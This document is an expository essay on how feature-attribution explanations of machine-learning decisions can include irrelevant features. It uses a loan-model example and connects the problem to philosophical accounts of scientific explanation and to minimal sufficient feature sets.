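# Relevance criteria for feature-attribution explanations of model decisions

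## What feature attributions say and how they reproduce an output

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model in terms of the model's inputs. The model is a function f that takes a list of input features x₁, …, xₙ (the entries on an application form, the words of a review, the patches of an image) and returns an output such as a class, a probability or a price. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attribution as either a score for every feature or a selected subset of the features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists feature attributions alongside counterfactual explanations (how the decision could have changed), explanations by example, and simpler substitute models. Vidal and Ferry warn that such after-the-fact explanations can be "misleading,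 unstable, or manipulable".

Many attribution methods offer some assurance that the explanation recovers the model's output, but this does not show that the decision rests on the features in the explanation. Suppose a lender's model has three yes-or-no inputs: high income, no past default, and large shoes. It approves the loan (output 1) if income is high and there is no past default, and otherwise rejects it (output 0). Shoe size is a dummy feature, meaning that the output never depends on it for any applicant. One applicant has a high income, no past default and large shoes, and the model approves the loan. The fact to be explained, or explanandum, is that the output was 1. An explanation of this approval that includes shoe size includes an irrelevant input, however well it recovers the output.

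### Four ways to compute an attribution

A gradient-based score is the derivative of the output with respect to a feature, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network yields all the derivatives, so the method takes little compute, but the scores describe only how the output behaves close to the input. If the lender's threshold for high income is £40,000 and the applicant earns £60,000, a change of a few pounds has no effect on the output. Income then scores zero, although a fall to £30,000 would lead to rejection. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of current methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note the same failure wherever a network's output is locally flat. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, addresses this by accumulating the derivatives along a straight line from a reference input to the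 actual one.

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple substitute model around the input. It makes altered copies of the input with parts switched off, for example by dropping words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It then runs the original model on every copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original input, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The coefficients are the scores. In the paper's illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis while the absence of fatigue counts against it.

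SHAP starts from a base value, the output expected when nothing is known about this applicant, and divides the difference between that value and the actual output among the features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) calculate each feature's share using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which features can be introduced.

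Anchors returns a subset of the input's features instead of scores. Its explanation is a rule, a conjunction of conditions that the input meets. The method searches for a rule under which the model almost always repeats its output while the rest of the input varies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, set "almost always" at 95 per cent. For a model trained on data from an online lender, one of their rules for the prediction "bad loan" was a FICO score (a US credit rating) of at most 649. Rules are judged by precision, the share of inputs meeting the rule on which the prediction stays the same, and coverage, the share of all inputs that meet the rule. Among sufficiently precise rules, the method chooses one with wide coverage. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up the search, keeps both measures.

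Attribution methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement comes from a choice that users rarely see.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A claim that income mattered compares the actual case with one in which income is missing. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) find this comparison in 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, and trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Most models, however, cannot take an input with a missing value. The lender's rule has no output for an applicant whose income is unknown, so whoever computes the attribution has to substitute something for the missing income. Even a raw gradient involves a choice of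 comparison, because it compares the input with one an infinitesimal step away.

Suppose the lender has records of 400 past applicants, 200 with high income and 200 without. Large shoes happen to be correlated with high income, since 190 of the high earners have them and only 10 of the low earners do. In each of these groups, half have no past default. We then remove income from the approved applicant's features and keep the clean record and the large shoes.

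| What stands in for income | Output without income | A method that does this |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reference value, here "low" | 0 | Integrated Gradients |
| Incomes drawn from all 400 applicants | 0.50 | Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP |
| Incomes of applicants with a clean record and large shoes | 0.95 | SHAP in its conditional form |
| Nothing: a new model trained without income | about 0.95 | Shapley regression values |

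Removing income therefore lowers the applicant's output by 1, 0.5 or 0.05, although the lender's rule is the same in every row. In the conditional version, income appears to have almost no effect, because shoe size predicts it. The value function is the rule that assigns an output to a subset of features while treating the others as unknown. Specialists disagree on which value function to use. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability. Janzing and colleagues, whose position Sarpong and Commey summarise, object that it conflates association with causation. Aas and colleagues defend the conditional version for risk management, arguing that the alternative evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data.

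With a fixed reference, the scores also depend on which value is chosen. Sarpong and Commey work through the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), which is the loan rule without shoe size. Against a reference applicant with low income and a past default, Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit. Against one with high income and a past default, it gives income 0 and the clean record 1. Both results are correct for their reference applicants, and in both the scores add up to 1.

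### Scores that add up to the output

Adding up is the most common sense in which an attribution reproduces an output. If φ₀ is the base value and φᵢ the score of feature i, then

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy; other authors call it completeness or efficiency. The lender approved 100 of the 400 past applicants, so if the base value φ₀ is the average output, it is 0.25, and the three scores must sum to 0.75. This slightly changes what is being explained, because the scores account for the output being 0.75 above average rather than for it being 1.

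This is one equation for n scores, so it leaves n − 1 of them free. Scores of 0.375 for income, 0.375 for the clean record and 0 for shoe size satisfy it, but so do scores of 0, 0 and 0.75, which credit the whole difference to shoe size. Sarpong and Commey point out that an actual attribution method can also give a nonzero score to a dummy feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a neural network and preserves the total at every layer, does so under some of its rules.

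### Subsets that preserve the output

An attribution that selects features can also reproduce the output in the sense that the output stays the same when the selected values are kept and the other features vary. How much this proves depends on how thoroughly one varies the other features. A common check, which Subhash and colleagues describe, resets them to reference values and runs the model once. If the reference is an applicant whom the lender would approve anyway, even an attribution that selects no features passes this check for an approval. Anchors is stricter because the output must stay the same for most inputs drawn from some distribution.

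The strictest version comes from formal explainability, a field that seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees. A set S of features is sufficient for the output f(x) if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) uses this definition, and *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls the notion widely adopted. For the approved applicant, income and the clean record are sufficient together, but income alone is not, because a past default would reverse the decision.

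Sufficiency fails as a test of relevance because every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. Let S be sufficient for f(x), and let T be any set that contains S. Any input z that agrees with x on T also agrees with x on S, so f(z) = f(x). Therefore T is sufficient. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives the same argument for weak abductive explanations, the field's term for sufficient sets that may contain unnecessary members.

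Adding shoe size to income and the clean record therefore leaves the set sufficient. If T is the set of all features, it is sufficient for every output of every model, because the only input that agrees with x on every feature is x itself. This holds even for a model that approves everyone regardless of what is on the form. The number of padded sets also grows quickly with the number of unused fields. If a form has 20 fields and the rule uses two, the sets sufficient for approval are exactly those that contain both, so there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) of them, half of which include shoe size.

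Ordinary practice can produce padded sets. A decision tree might split first on shoe size and then, on both branches, on income and past defaults, and still compute the lender's rule exactly. Anyone who explains the approval by reading off the path through the tree will report large shoes, high income and no default. This set is sufficient, but shoe size is superfluous. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) is about this kind of redundancy.

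*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a precursor of Anchors, already notes that a rule can trivially be made "perfectly precise (yet useless)" by making it so specific that only the explained input meets it. The method searches for the shortest precise rule instead. With a threshold below 100 per cent, the superset argument no longer holds at every step. For example, suppose an approved applicant has small shoes and the test cases are drawn from the past applicants who meet the rule. The rule "no past default" has a precision of 0.5, and adding "small shoes" lowers it to 0.05, because few people with small shoes have high incomes. The full list of features is still perfectly precise.

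The threshold also allows a new kind of error. For the original applicant, who has large shoes, the rule "no past default and large shoes" has a precision of exactly 0.95 among the past applicants who meet it, so it qualifies as an anchor even though it omits income. This result depends on how the test cases are drawn. In the precursor's experiments with tabular data, the rule's features stay fixed and all the other values come from randomly chosen rows, which breaks the link between shoes and income. With test cases drawn this way, the rule's precision falls to 0.5 and it no longer qualifies as an anchor.

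### Substitute models that agree nearby

A substitute model g reproduces an output if g gives the same answer as f, or nearly the same, on inputs near x. This is LIME's aim, and it differs from adding up. Fit a linear formula to the loan rule over the eight combinations of its three yes-or-no inputs, with equal weight on each. The best fit is

g = −0.25 + 0.5 × (high income) + 0.5 × (no default) + 0 × (large shoes).

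For the approved applicant, g equals 0.75, so its terms do not add up to the output of 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, g approves and rejects in the same cases as the lender. Lundberg and Lee observe more generally that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee local accuracy.

Shoe size gets no weight here because it varies independently of income across the eight combinations. Among real applicants, the two are correlated. Some methods fit their substitute model to actual data. MAPLE, for example, weights the training points near the input and fits a linear model to them. Among the 400 past applicants, the rule "approve if shoes are large and there is no past default" matches the lender's decision in 390 cases, or 97.5 per cent. The exceptions are five high earners with small shoes and five low earners with large shoes, none of whom has a past default. If shoe size had tracked income perfectly,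 the rule would have matched every decision, and a linear model could have divided the weight between the two features in any proportion and fit equally well.

If someone changes the shoes but not the income, the substitute rejects an applicant whom the lender still approves. The substitute's fit on past applicants would have looked excellent despite this error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well a substitute fits on the altered copies, which is useful when the copies vary the features separately.

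### What reproduction leaves open

Errors of this kind matter to the person who receives the explanation. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. This applicant needs a list with no false positives, so acting on a listed feature should change the output. Shoes would be a false positive because changing them would not affect the output.

Besides reproducing the output, an explanation is usually expected to be short. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a common assumption that smaller explanations are more meaningful, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) appeals to Occam's razor in requiring that no feature can be dropped from a sufficient set. This works for the loan approval, where shoe size drops out and income and the clean record stay. But brevity does not determine how to divide a sum among features, and it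 does not favor the true rule over the false one about shoes and defaults, since both have two conditions.

To explain an output, an attribution seems to need to meet some condition about relevance as well as reproduce the output, and relevance has more than one meaning. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several ways for a feature to be irrelevant: the model's function may not depend on it, it may be statistically independent of the outcome, or an intervention on it may have no effect. Shoe size is irrelevant to the lender's function but statistically related to the outcome, since the lender approved 47.5 per cent of past applicants with large shoes and 2.5 per cent of those with small ones. The question of what must be added to reproduction to make an explanation is older than these models. Philosophers of science faced a version of it over valid derivations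 that contain irrelevant premises.

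## Irrelevant premises in scientific explanation

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of scientific explanation treated an explanation as a kind of argument. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that we explain an event by deriving a description of it from general laws and facts about the case. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer in hot water, whose column drops briefly before rising. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and has just been put in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand with heat, that mercury expands more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury and the column rises.

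Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "involving laws"). An explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The description of the event follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. The premises have empirical content, so someone could in principle test them.
4. The premises are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim note that the third condition follows from the first, because premises that entail an observable event can be tested by that event. They require truth, not just strong evidence, because otherwise an account could be a correct explanation and stop being one when new evidence came in. The second condition excludes one kind of irrelevant premise. If someone adds the law of gravity to the thermometer derivation, the result follows without it, so the condition excludes that law. As worded,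 however, the condition covers only laws, not particular facts.

An argument of this form shows that the event was to be expected. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that the same argument could have been used to predict the event if someone had constructed it in time. An attribution that reproduces a model's output is similar because it shows how to get from the explanation to the output.

### Two sound arguments that explain nothing

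Henry Kyburg published a counterexample in 1965, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* retells. A witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. Someone puts the salt in water, and it dissolves. Here is a derivation:

- All hexed table salt dissolves in water.
- This sample is hexed table salt, and someone put it in water.
- Therefore this sample dissolved.

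The conclusion follows from the premises. The generalization is true, because all table salt dissolves, and anyone with salt and water can test it. The derivation requires the generalization because no other premise connects the hex to dissolving. All four conditions hold, yet the hex had nothing to do with the salt dissolving.

Wesley Salmon's 1971 example has the same structure. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. Again the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the derivation needs the generalization, but most people would deny that it explains why Jones is not pregnant.

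The hex and the birth control pills are irrelevant in different ways. Hexing salt never affects whether it dissolves, so the hex resembles a dummy feature. The pills do prevent pregnancy in many women, but they are irrelevant here because Jones is a man. A test of whether a factor ever matters would therefore identify the hex as irrelevant but not the pills.

Extending the second condition to every premise, so that the derivation must need each particular fact as well as each law, does not exclude the hex. The generalization covers only hexed salt, so the conclusion no longer follows if we delete "hexed" from the description of the sample. To exclude the hex, we have to compare the law with a wider one, "all table salt dissolves in water", and none of the four conditions requires that comparison.

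Hempel distinguished laws from accidental truths, such as the claim that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald. The claim that all hexed table salt dissolves is not accidental in this way, because if the witch had hexed another sample, that sample would have dissolved too. A defender of the model could still deny that this claim is a law, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the defender would need a principled reason, and Hempel himself never found a satisfactory definition of a law.

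Philip Kitcher's unificationist account makes the comparison with wider laws systematic. The best explanations, on this account, belong to the set of argument patterns that yields the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. A separate pattern for hexed salt is excluded because it would add to the number of patterns without adding a conclusion. Anchors' preference for wide coverage works similarly. Among the lender's 400 past applicants, the rule "high income, no past default and large shoes" covers 95 people. Without the shoes, the rule covers 100 and is just as precise, so the method would select it over the longer rule. But an economical derivation does not always reflect what depends on what. In Newtonian mechanics, one can derive the planets' present motions from their future positions as economically as the other way round, yet we ordinarily count only the derivation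 from present to future as explanatory.

Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". An argument has to support its conclusion, and adding an irrelevant true premise doesn't weaken that support. For the same reason, a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when shoe size is added. But a person who asks why Jones is not pregnant wants to know what the outcome depended on, and an answer that mentions his birth control pills misleads them about that. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon says that explaining a fact requires information that makes a difference to whether it occurs.

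The history of scurvy, recounted in *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025), shows the practical harm of not knowing what an outcome depends on. In 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons for all sailors, knowing that lemons prevented scurvy but not which property mattered. People boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper tubes, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed without anyone knowing why. The identification of vitamin C in 1933 explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version.

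### How far the parallel with attributions goes

We can put the lender's approval in the same form as the salt argument. The model approves every applicant with a high income, no past default and large shoes. This applicant has all three, so the model approves this applicant. Both premises are true and the derivation needs the generalization, but shoe size is irrelevant. Here the model's fixed function replaces the laws of nature, the applicant's details replace the particular facts, and running the model replaces deduction.

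An irrelevant feature is most like an irrelevant premise when the attribution selects features, because a selection of features can be read as a rule. The parallel is weaker for a list of scores, which is not an argument. We can delete an irrelevant premise and leave the others alone, but if we lower the score of an irrelevant feature such as shoe size, we have to raise another feature's score to keep the sum the same. An irrelevant feature's score therefore distorts the rest of the explanation.

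Many attributions also fail Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition. A substitute model such as LIME's approximates the original only near one input, so its formula is false as a general description. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a critique of the word "explainable" in explainable AI, Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a substitute in perfect agreement with the original would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original.

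Irrelevance is also easier to detect in a model than in nature. Chemists had to work out from experiments what makes salt dissolve. Anyone with access to the lender's model can change the shoe size on an application, run the model again and see that the output stays the same. A single change can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. But the function is fixed, and one can evaluate it on inputs that no applicant has ever submitted.

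### Relevance as a difference in probability

Salmon's first remedy was to stop treating explanations as arguments and to define relevance statistically. Let A be a population and B the attribute that we want to explain. An attribute C is statistically relevant to B within A if and only if

P(B | A.C) ≠ P(B | A),

where the dot means "and". Among men, the probability of pregnancy is 0 with or without the pills, so the pills are statistically irrelevant. Among women, they are relevant. A hex is irrelevant among samples of table salt in water, because the probability of dissolving is 1 either way.

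An explanation in Salmon's statistical-relevance model uses a homogeneous partition of A. This is a division of A into cells such that every member of A belongs to exactly one cell, B has a different probability in each cell, and no further attribute divides any cell into parts with different probabilities of B. The explanation of why some member x of A has B then consists of three items:

- the probability of B in A as a whole
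- a homogeneous partition of A, with the probability of B in each cell
- the cell to which x belongs

Salmon illustrates this with patients who have a streptococcal infection. Some strains resist penicillin, and penicillin helps only against the others. Suppose half of all patients have a non-resistant strain and receive penicillin, and the probabilities of a quick recovery are as follows. (The numbers are for illustration. The example requires only that the last three be equal and the first be different.)

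| Penicillin | Strain | Probability of quick recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Non-resistant | 0.9 |
| Yes | Resistant | 0.1 |
| No | Non-resistant | 0.1 |
| No | Resistant | 0.1 |

The last three rows form a single cell, because different cells must have different probabilities. The partition therefore has two cells: patients who took penicillin for a non-resistant strain, and everyone else. For a patient in the first group who recovered quickly, the explanation is that half of all patients recover quickly, that the probability is 0.9 in one cell and 0.1 in the other, and that this patient belongs to the cell with 0.9. The patient's shoe size is left out because it would split a cell without changing the probability.

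The model also covers unlikely outcomes. If an untreated patient with a resistant strain recovers quickly, the explanation takes the same form, although this patient's chance was only 0.1. The same information explains why another patient in that cell did not recover quickly. Salmon accepted this consequence, which many people find strange. Hempel's account of statistical explanation, by contrast, required the explanation to make the outcome highly probable. According to Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Hempel's models are meant to show that an event was to be expected, whereas the statistical-relevance model is meant to show how the event fits into patterns in the world. On the second view, relevant information can explain an outcome without allowing anyone to predict it.

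For the lender, the partition has two cells. The 100 past applicants with a high income and no past default have an approval probability of 1, and the other 300 have a probability of 0. Shoe size is statistically relevant in the population as a whole but makes no difference within each cell, so the explanation omits it. This improves on a simple correlation, which would count shoe size as relevant.

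The statistical-relevance explanation works less well for rejections. Suppose one rejected applicant had a high income and a past default, and another had a low income and a clean record. Both belong to the cell of 300, so they get the same explanation, even though the first applicant's only obstacle was the default and the second's was income. An attribution is supposed to show which factors mattered for a particular applicant, but the partition only identifies those that matter in the population.

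### Why statistics were not enough

Salmon had assumed that statistical relevance captures causal relations completely. It does not, because different causal structures can produce the same statistics. Salmon's survey of the second decade includes the example of a barometer whose reading drops sharply before a storm. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the drop and the storm. Let A be the reading, B the pressure and C the storm. The structure is A ← B → C, and the joint probability is

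P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B).

Now imagine a world in which the reading controls the pressure and the pressure causes the storm, so the structure is A → B → C. The joint probability is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B).

P(B) × P(A | B) and P(A) × P(B | A) both equal the probability of A and B together, so any set of statistics that fits one structure also fits the other. In both, the reading is correlated with the storm, and the correlation disappears once we know the pressure. But forcing the needle down makes a storm more likely only in the imaginary world. James Woodward later built an account of explanation around manipulations of this kind.

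By 1984 Salmon had given up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms. His causal-mechanical model explains an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it. A causal process is one that can transmit a mark. For example, a scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a change to its shape at one point does not persist unless someone keeps making it. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and both are dented.

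Salmon's account distinguishes causal processes from shadows, but Hitchcock objected that it does not identify which features of a process are relevant to an explanation. When a billiard player strikes the cue ball, the cue gives the ball momentum and leaves some chalk on it. The ball carries both to the collision. Only the momentum is relevant to where the balls go next, yet the chalk is just as good a mark. The same problem affects Salmon's example of John Jones, who takes birth control pills. When he swallows a pill, it dissolves, enters his bloodstream and undergoes chemical changes. Tracing these causal processes does not show that the pills are irrelevant to his not being pregnant.

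A neural network can have the same property. Suppose a network codes each of the lender's three inputs as 1 or 0. One internal unit adds up income, clean record and shoe size, and another copies shoe size. The network subtracts the second unit from the first and approves the applicant if the result is at least 2. The subtraction cancels out shoe size, so the network computes the lender's rule. Someone who traced shoe size through the network would find a connection to the output, even though shoe size has no effect on it.

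In 1997 Salmon accepted the objection and held that explanation requires both statistical relevance and connecting causal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether this combination works, since two different causal hypotheses might agree on both the statistics and the processes. Michael Strevens instead keeps only the causes that made a difference to the event.

### Relevance that depends on the question

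In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that philosophers had been wrong to look for a single relation between theories and facts. The context of the question settles three things: the topic, which is the fact being asked about; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind; and the relevance relation, which is the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives. For example, an engineer who asks why a conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and another is not, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. The engineer may be asking about the cause of the warping or its purpose.

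The choice of contrast class changes attributions in practice. If we compare the approved applicant with someone who also has a clean record but has a low income, income explains why the model approved only one of them. If we compare the applicant with a high earner who has a past default, the clean record explains the difference. Integrated Gradients gives different scores for different reference applicants for the same reason. This dependence is harmless because each contrast gives us a different fact to explain. Once the contrast is specified, the answer no longer depends on anyone's interests.

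Van Fraassen's relevance relation is more controversial. In one of his own examples, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but the builder chose the height to produce a shadow of that length, so the shadow also seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen places no limits on what can be a relevance relation, so for any two true statements, some relation makes one relevant to the other. For example, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain the time of someone's death.

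The same could happen with the loan if we defined a feature as relevant whenever it has a nonzero score in some set of scores that adds up to the output. The attribution that gives shoe size the whole difference of 0.75 would then count as an explanation of the approval. Van Fraassen can answer that a scientific explanation must use relations that current science accepts, and that astral influence is not one of them. But this answer gives no guidance where scientists disagree about what explains what, as specialists in feature attribution do when they disagree about which value function to use.

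Expressivists about relevance try to answer the objection without assuming that relevance relations exist in nature. They borrow the idea from ethics, where expressivists hold that a person who calls murder wrong expresses an attitude rather than describing a moral fact. Similarly, a person who calls a relation explanatorily relevant expresses acceptance of norms that permit its use in answering certain why-questions. Whether the cited facts are true remains an ordinary factual matter. The norms depend on which answers ought to satisfy people, not on which answers happen to satisfy them. A norm can be justified by helping people predict and control events, which appeals to astral influence do not do.

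Part of the case for expressivism is that some disputes about relevance seem to make no practical difference. Hempel counts a law of nature as part of the reason why a falling stone reaches a certain speed, while Bradford Skow holds that only causes and grounds are reasons why an event occurs. Scientists who followed either philosopher would make the same predictions about falling stones. Disputes about attributions often do make a practical difference, because applicants may act on what they hear. If we judge norms of relevance by their use for control, an attribution to shoe size fails whether or not relevance is a feature of the world. Expressivism gives us a reason to ask what an explanation is for before choosing a criterion, though it doesn't determine which one to choose.

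### Whether these accounts apply to neural networks

Philosophers disagree about whether accounts of scientific explanation apply to machine learning. Boge and Mosig name Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman among the critics. They describe Räz, Baron, Watson and Floridi as more optimistic, along with Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose 2021 paper Páez regards as the most developed defence.

Páez reports that Erasmus and colleagues argue that four established models of explanation, including the deductive-nomological and causal-mechanical ones, apply to neural networks as they do to any natural phenomenon. Their main premise is that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. If we replace one law in a derivation with many laws that together entail it, the derivation becomes harder to follow but remains a derivation. They would explain why a network assigned an image to a class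 by deducing the classification from the network's architecture, all its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the rule that it outputs the most probable class, and the image's pixel values.

Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, a derivation of this kind does not show which inputs were relevant, because it contains every pixel and every weight. For a network that computes the lender's rule, it would contain the applicant's shoe size and all the weights that act on it. Their argument from complexity relies on the fact that extra premises do not damage a deduction, which is why Salmon called irrelevancies harmless in arguments. Erasmus and colleagues say they make no claim about how good such an explanation is. They may have shown that a network's output always has an explanation in Hempel's sense, but a derivation that cites the hex to explain why hexed salt dissolves is also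 an explanation in that sense.

Páez makes three objections to the deductive-nomological version. First, the weights have no clear meaning in terms of the original features, because the network combines its inputs in nonlinear ways. Second, many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so nobody can verify which weights produced the output, or therefore whether the premises are true. Third, a list of one network's weights states only particular facts, whereas Hempel required laws to be general.

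The objection about verification seems too strong. A developer can open the file and read the network's weights, even though many other settings would also fit the training data. The objection has more force for outsiders, who often cannot see the weights. The objection about meaning bears more directly on relevance, because someone could check every step of the full derivation and still not know what the decision depended on.

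Páez may well be right that a network's weights are not laws, but relevance does not depend on whether a generalization is a law. "All hexed salt dissolves in water" is plausibly a law, yet it includes an irrelevant factor, the hex. The lender's rule is one company's policy and covers only eight combinations of inputs, so Hempel would not have called it a law, but it still shows exactly which inputs can affect the decision.

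Páez's criticism is more convincing for Hempel's statistical model. Erasmus and colleagues use details of the training process to explain why a network's outputs are accurate in general. Páez replies that this changes what is being explained from a single output to the network's accuracy. If we learn only that a cat detector is reliable, we still don't know what in a particular picture led it to answer "cat".

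Páez also rejects the causal-mechanical version, arguing that the "signals" that pass between a network's units are numbers in a calculation, so calling them causal processes is only an analogy. The computer's circuits do contain physical processes, but nobody can match them to the network's operations, and each run may use different physical parts. Hitchcock's objection applies whether or not this argument succeeds. Even if the signals were genuine causal processes, tracing them would not show that income is relevant and shoe size is not, just as tracing the billiard ball does not show that momentum is relevant and chalk is not.

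Páez proposes replacing the goal of explanation with that of understanding, which people show by using what they know successfully. Following Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, he treats the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different as one sign of understanding. He is surprised that Erasmus and colleagues did not choose an account of explanation based on such counterfactuals, which does not need laws or physical mechanisms. He also warns that many counterfactual claims are impossible to verify. Claims about a model's output are easier to verify, since one can change the input and run the model.

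The ability to answer what-if questions is a better criterion of relevance than a complete derivation, but a set of features that guarantees the output is not enough to answer all such questions. If a high income and a clean record guarantee approval, then smaller shoes would have changed nothing. But we cannot infer that a lower income would have led to rejection, because another set of the applicant's features might also have guaranteed approval.

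## Minimal sufficient sets of features

Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower cannot. For an applicant with both, the high income is enough for approval, but the applicant could lose it and still get the loan because the guarantor is also enough. This lender's rule is the OR model, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two yes-or-no inputs is 1.

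Formal explainability has one definition for features that guarantee an output and another for features whose alteration would change it. A set S is minimal sufficient for the output f(x) if it meets two conditions:

- f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.
- For each feature i in S, some input z agrees with x on the rest of S but has f(z) ≠ f(x).

The second condition means that we cannot drop any single feature from S and keep it sufficient. We cannot drop several at once either, because every set that contains a sufficient set is itself sufficient. If S could lose three features and stay sufficient, it could also lose just one of them.

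A set Y is a minimal change set if some input z agrees with x on every feature outside Y and has f(z) ≠ f(x), and no smaller subset of Y has this property. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, treat a minimal sufficient set as an answer to the question of why the model made its prediction, and a minimal change set as an answer to the question of why it did not make another. The OR model has these sets:

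| Income, guarantor | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | {income}, {guarantor} | {income, guarantor} |
| 1, 0 | 1 | {income} | {income} |
| 0, 0 | 0 | {income, guarantor} | {income}, {guarantor} |

In every row, each minimal sufficient set shares a feature with each minimal change set. For any model, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal change set, and the same is true with the two kinds of set swapped. Marques-Silva and Huang trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults.

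A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every minimal change set. If S shares no feature with some change set Y, altering Y can change the output while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input z agrees with x on S but has a different output. The features on which z and x differ then include a minimal change set, which shares no feature with S. The other half of the result follows because altering a set can change the output exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient.

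A feature is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. By the duality, the relevant features are also the ones that appear in at least one minimal change set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a function of four binary features whose output at (0, 0, 1, 1) is 0. The minimal sufficient sets for this output are {1, 2} and {2, 4}, and the minimal change sets are {2} and {1, 4}. Feature 2 is therefore necessary, features 1 and 4 are relevant, and feature 3 is irrelevant to this output. Feature 3 is still not a dummy feature, which would never affect the output, because changing it from 1 to 0 at (0, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0.

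These definitions handle rejections better than Salmon's partition does. Salmon's model gives the same explanation when the first lender rejects a high earner with a past default and when it rejects a low earner with a clean record. The only minimal sufficient set is the past default for the high earner and the low income for the low earner.

### Dropping features one at a time

The deletion algorithm starts from the full list of features, which is always sufficient, and tries to drop each feature in turn. If the remaining features still guarantee the output, the feature stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. For the applicant whom the first lender approved, the steps are:

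1. Drop shoe size. Everyone with a high income and no past default gets a loan, so shoe size stays out.
2. Drop income. Someone with a low income and no past default does not get a loan, so income goes back in.
3. Drop the clean record. Someone with a high income and a past default does not get a loan, so the clean record goes back in.

The resulting set consists of income and the clean record. One pass is enough because a feature needed to preserve the output when more features are fixed is also needed when fewer are. The search therefore takes n checks for n features, even though they have 2ⁿ subsets.

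Each check has to account for earlier deletions, because two features may each be irrelevant on their own but critical together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAME*, a paper on explaining image classifiers. In the OR model at (1, 1), we can drop income or the guarantor, but not both.

The order in which we try to drop features determines which minimal set we find. If we try to drop income first, the explanation is the guarantor, and the reverse order gives income. Whoever runs the algorithm therefore has some control over the reason an applicant receives. If a lender approved anyone with a high income or a favoured postcode, it could always try to drop the postcode first, and explanations given to applicants who had both would never mention the postcode.

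One decision can have very many minimal sufficient sets. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets all 20, then each of the 184,756 possible choices of 10 conditions is a minimal sufficient set. Reporting only the necessary features would avoid an arbitrary choice among these sets, but neither this applicant nor the OR model at (1, 1) has any necessary features. Reporting every relevant feature would list all 20 conditions without showing that any 10 are enough.

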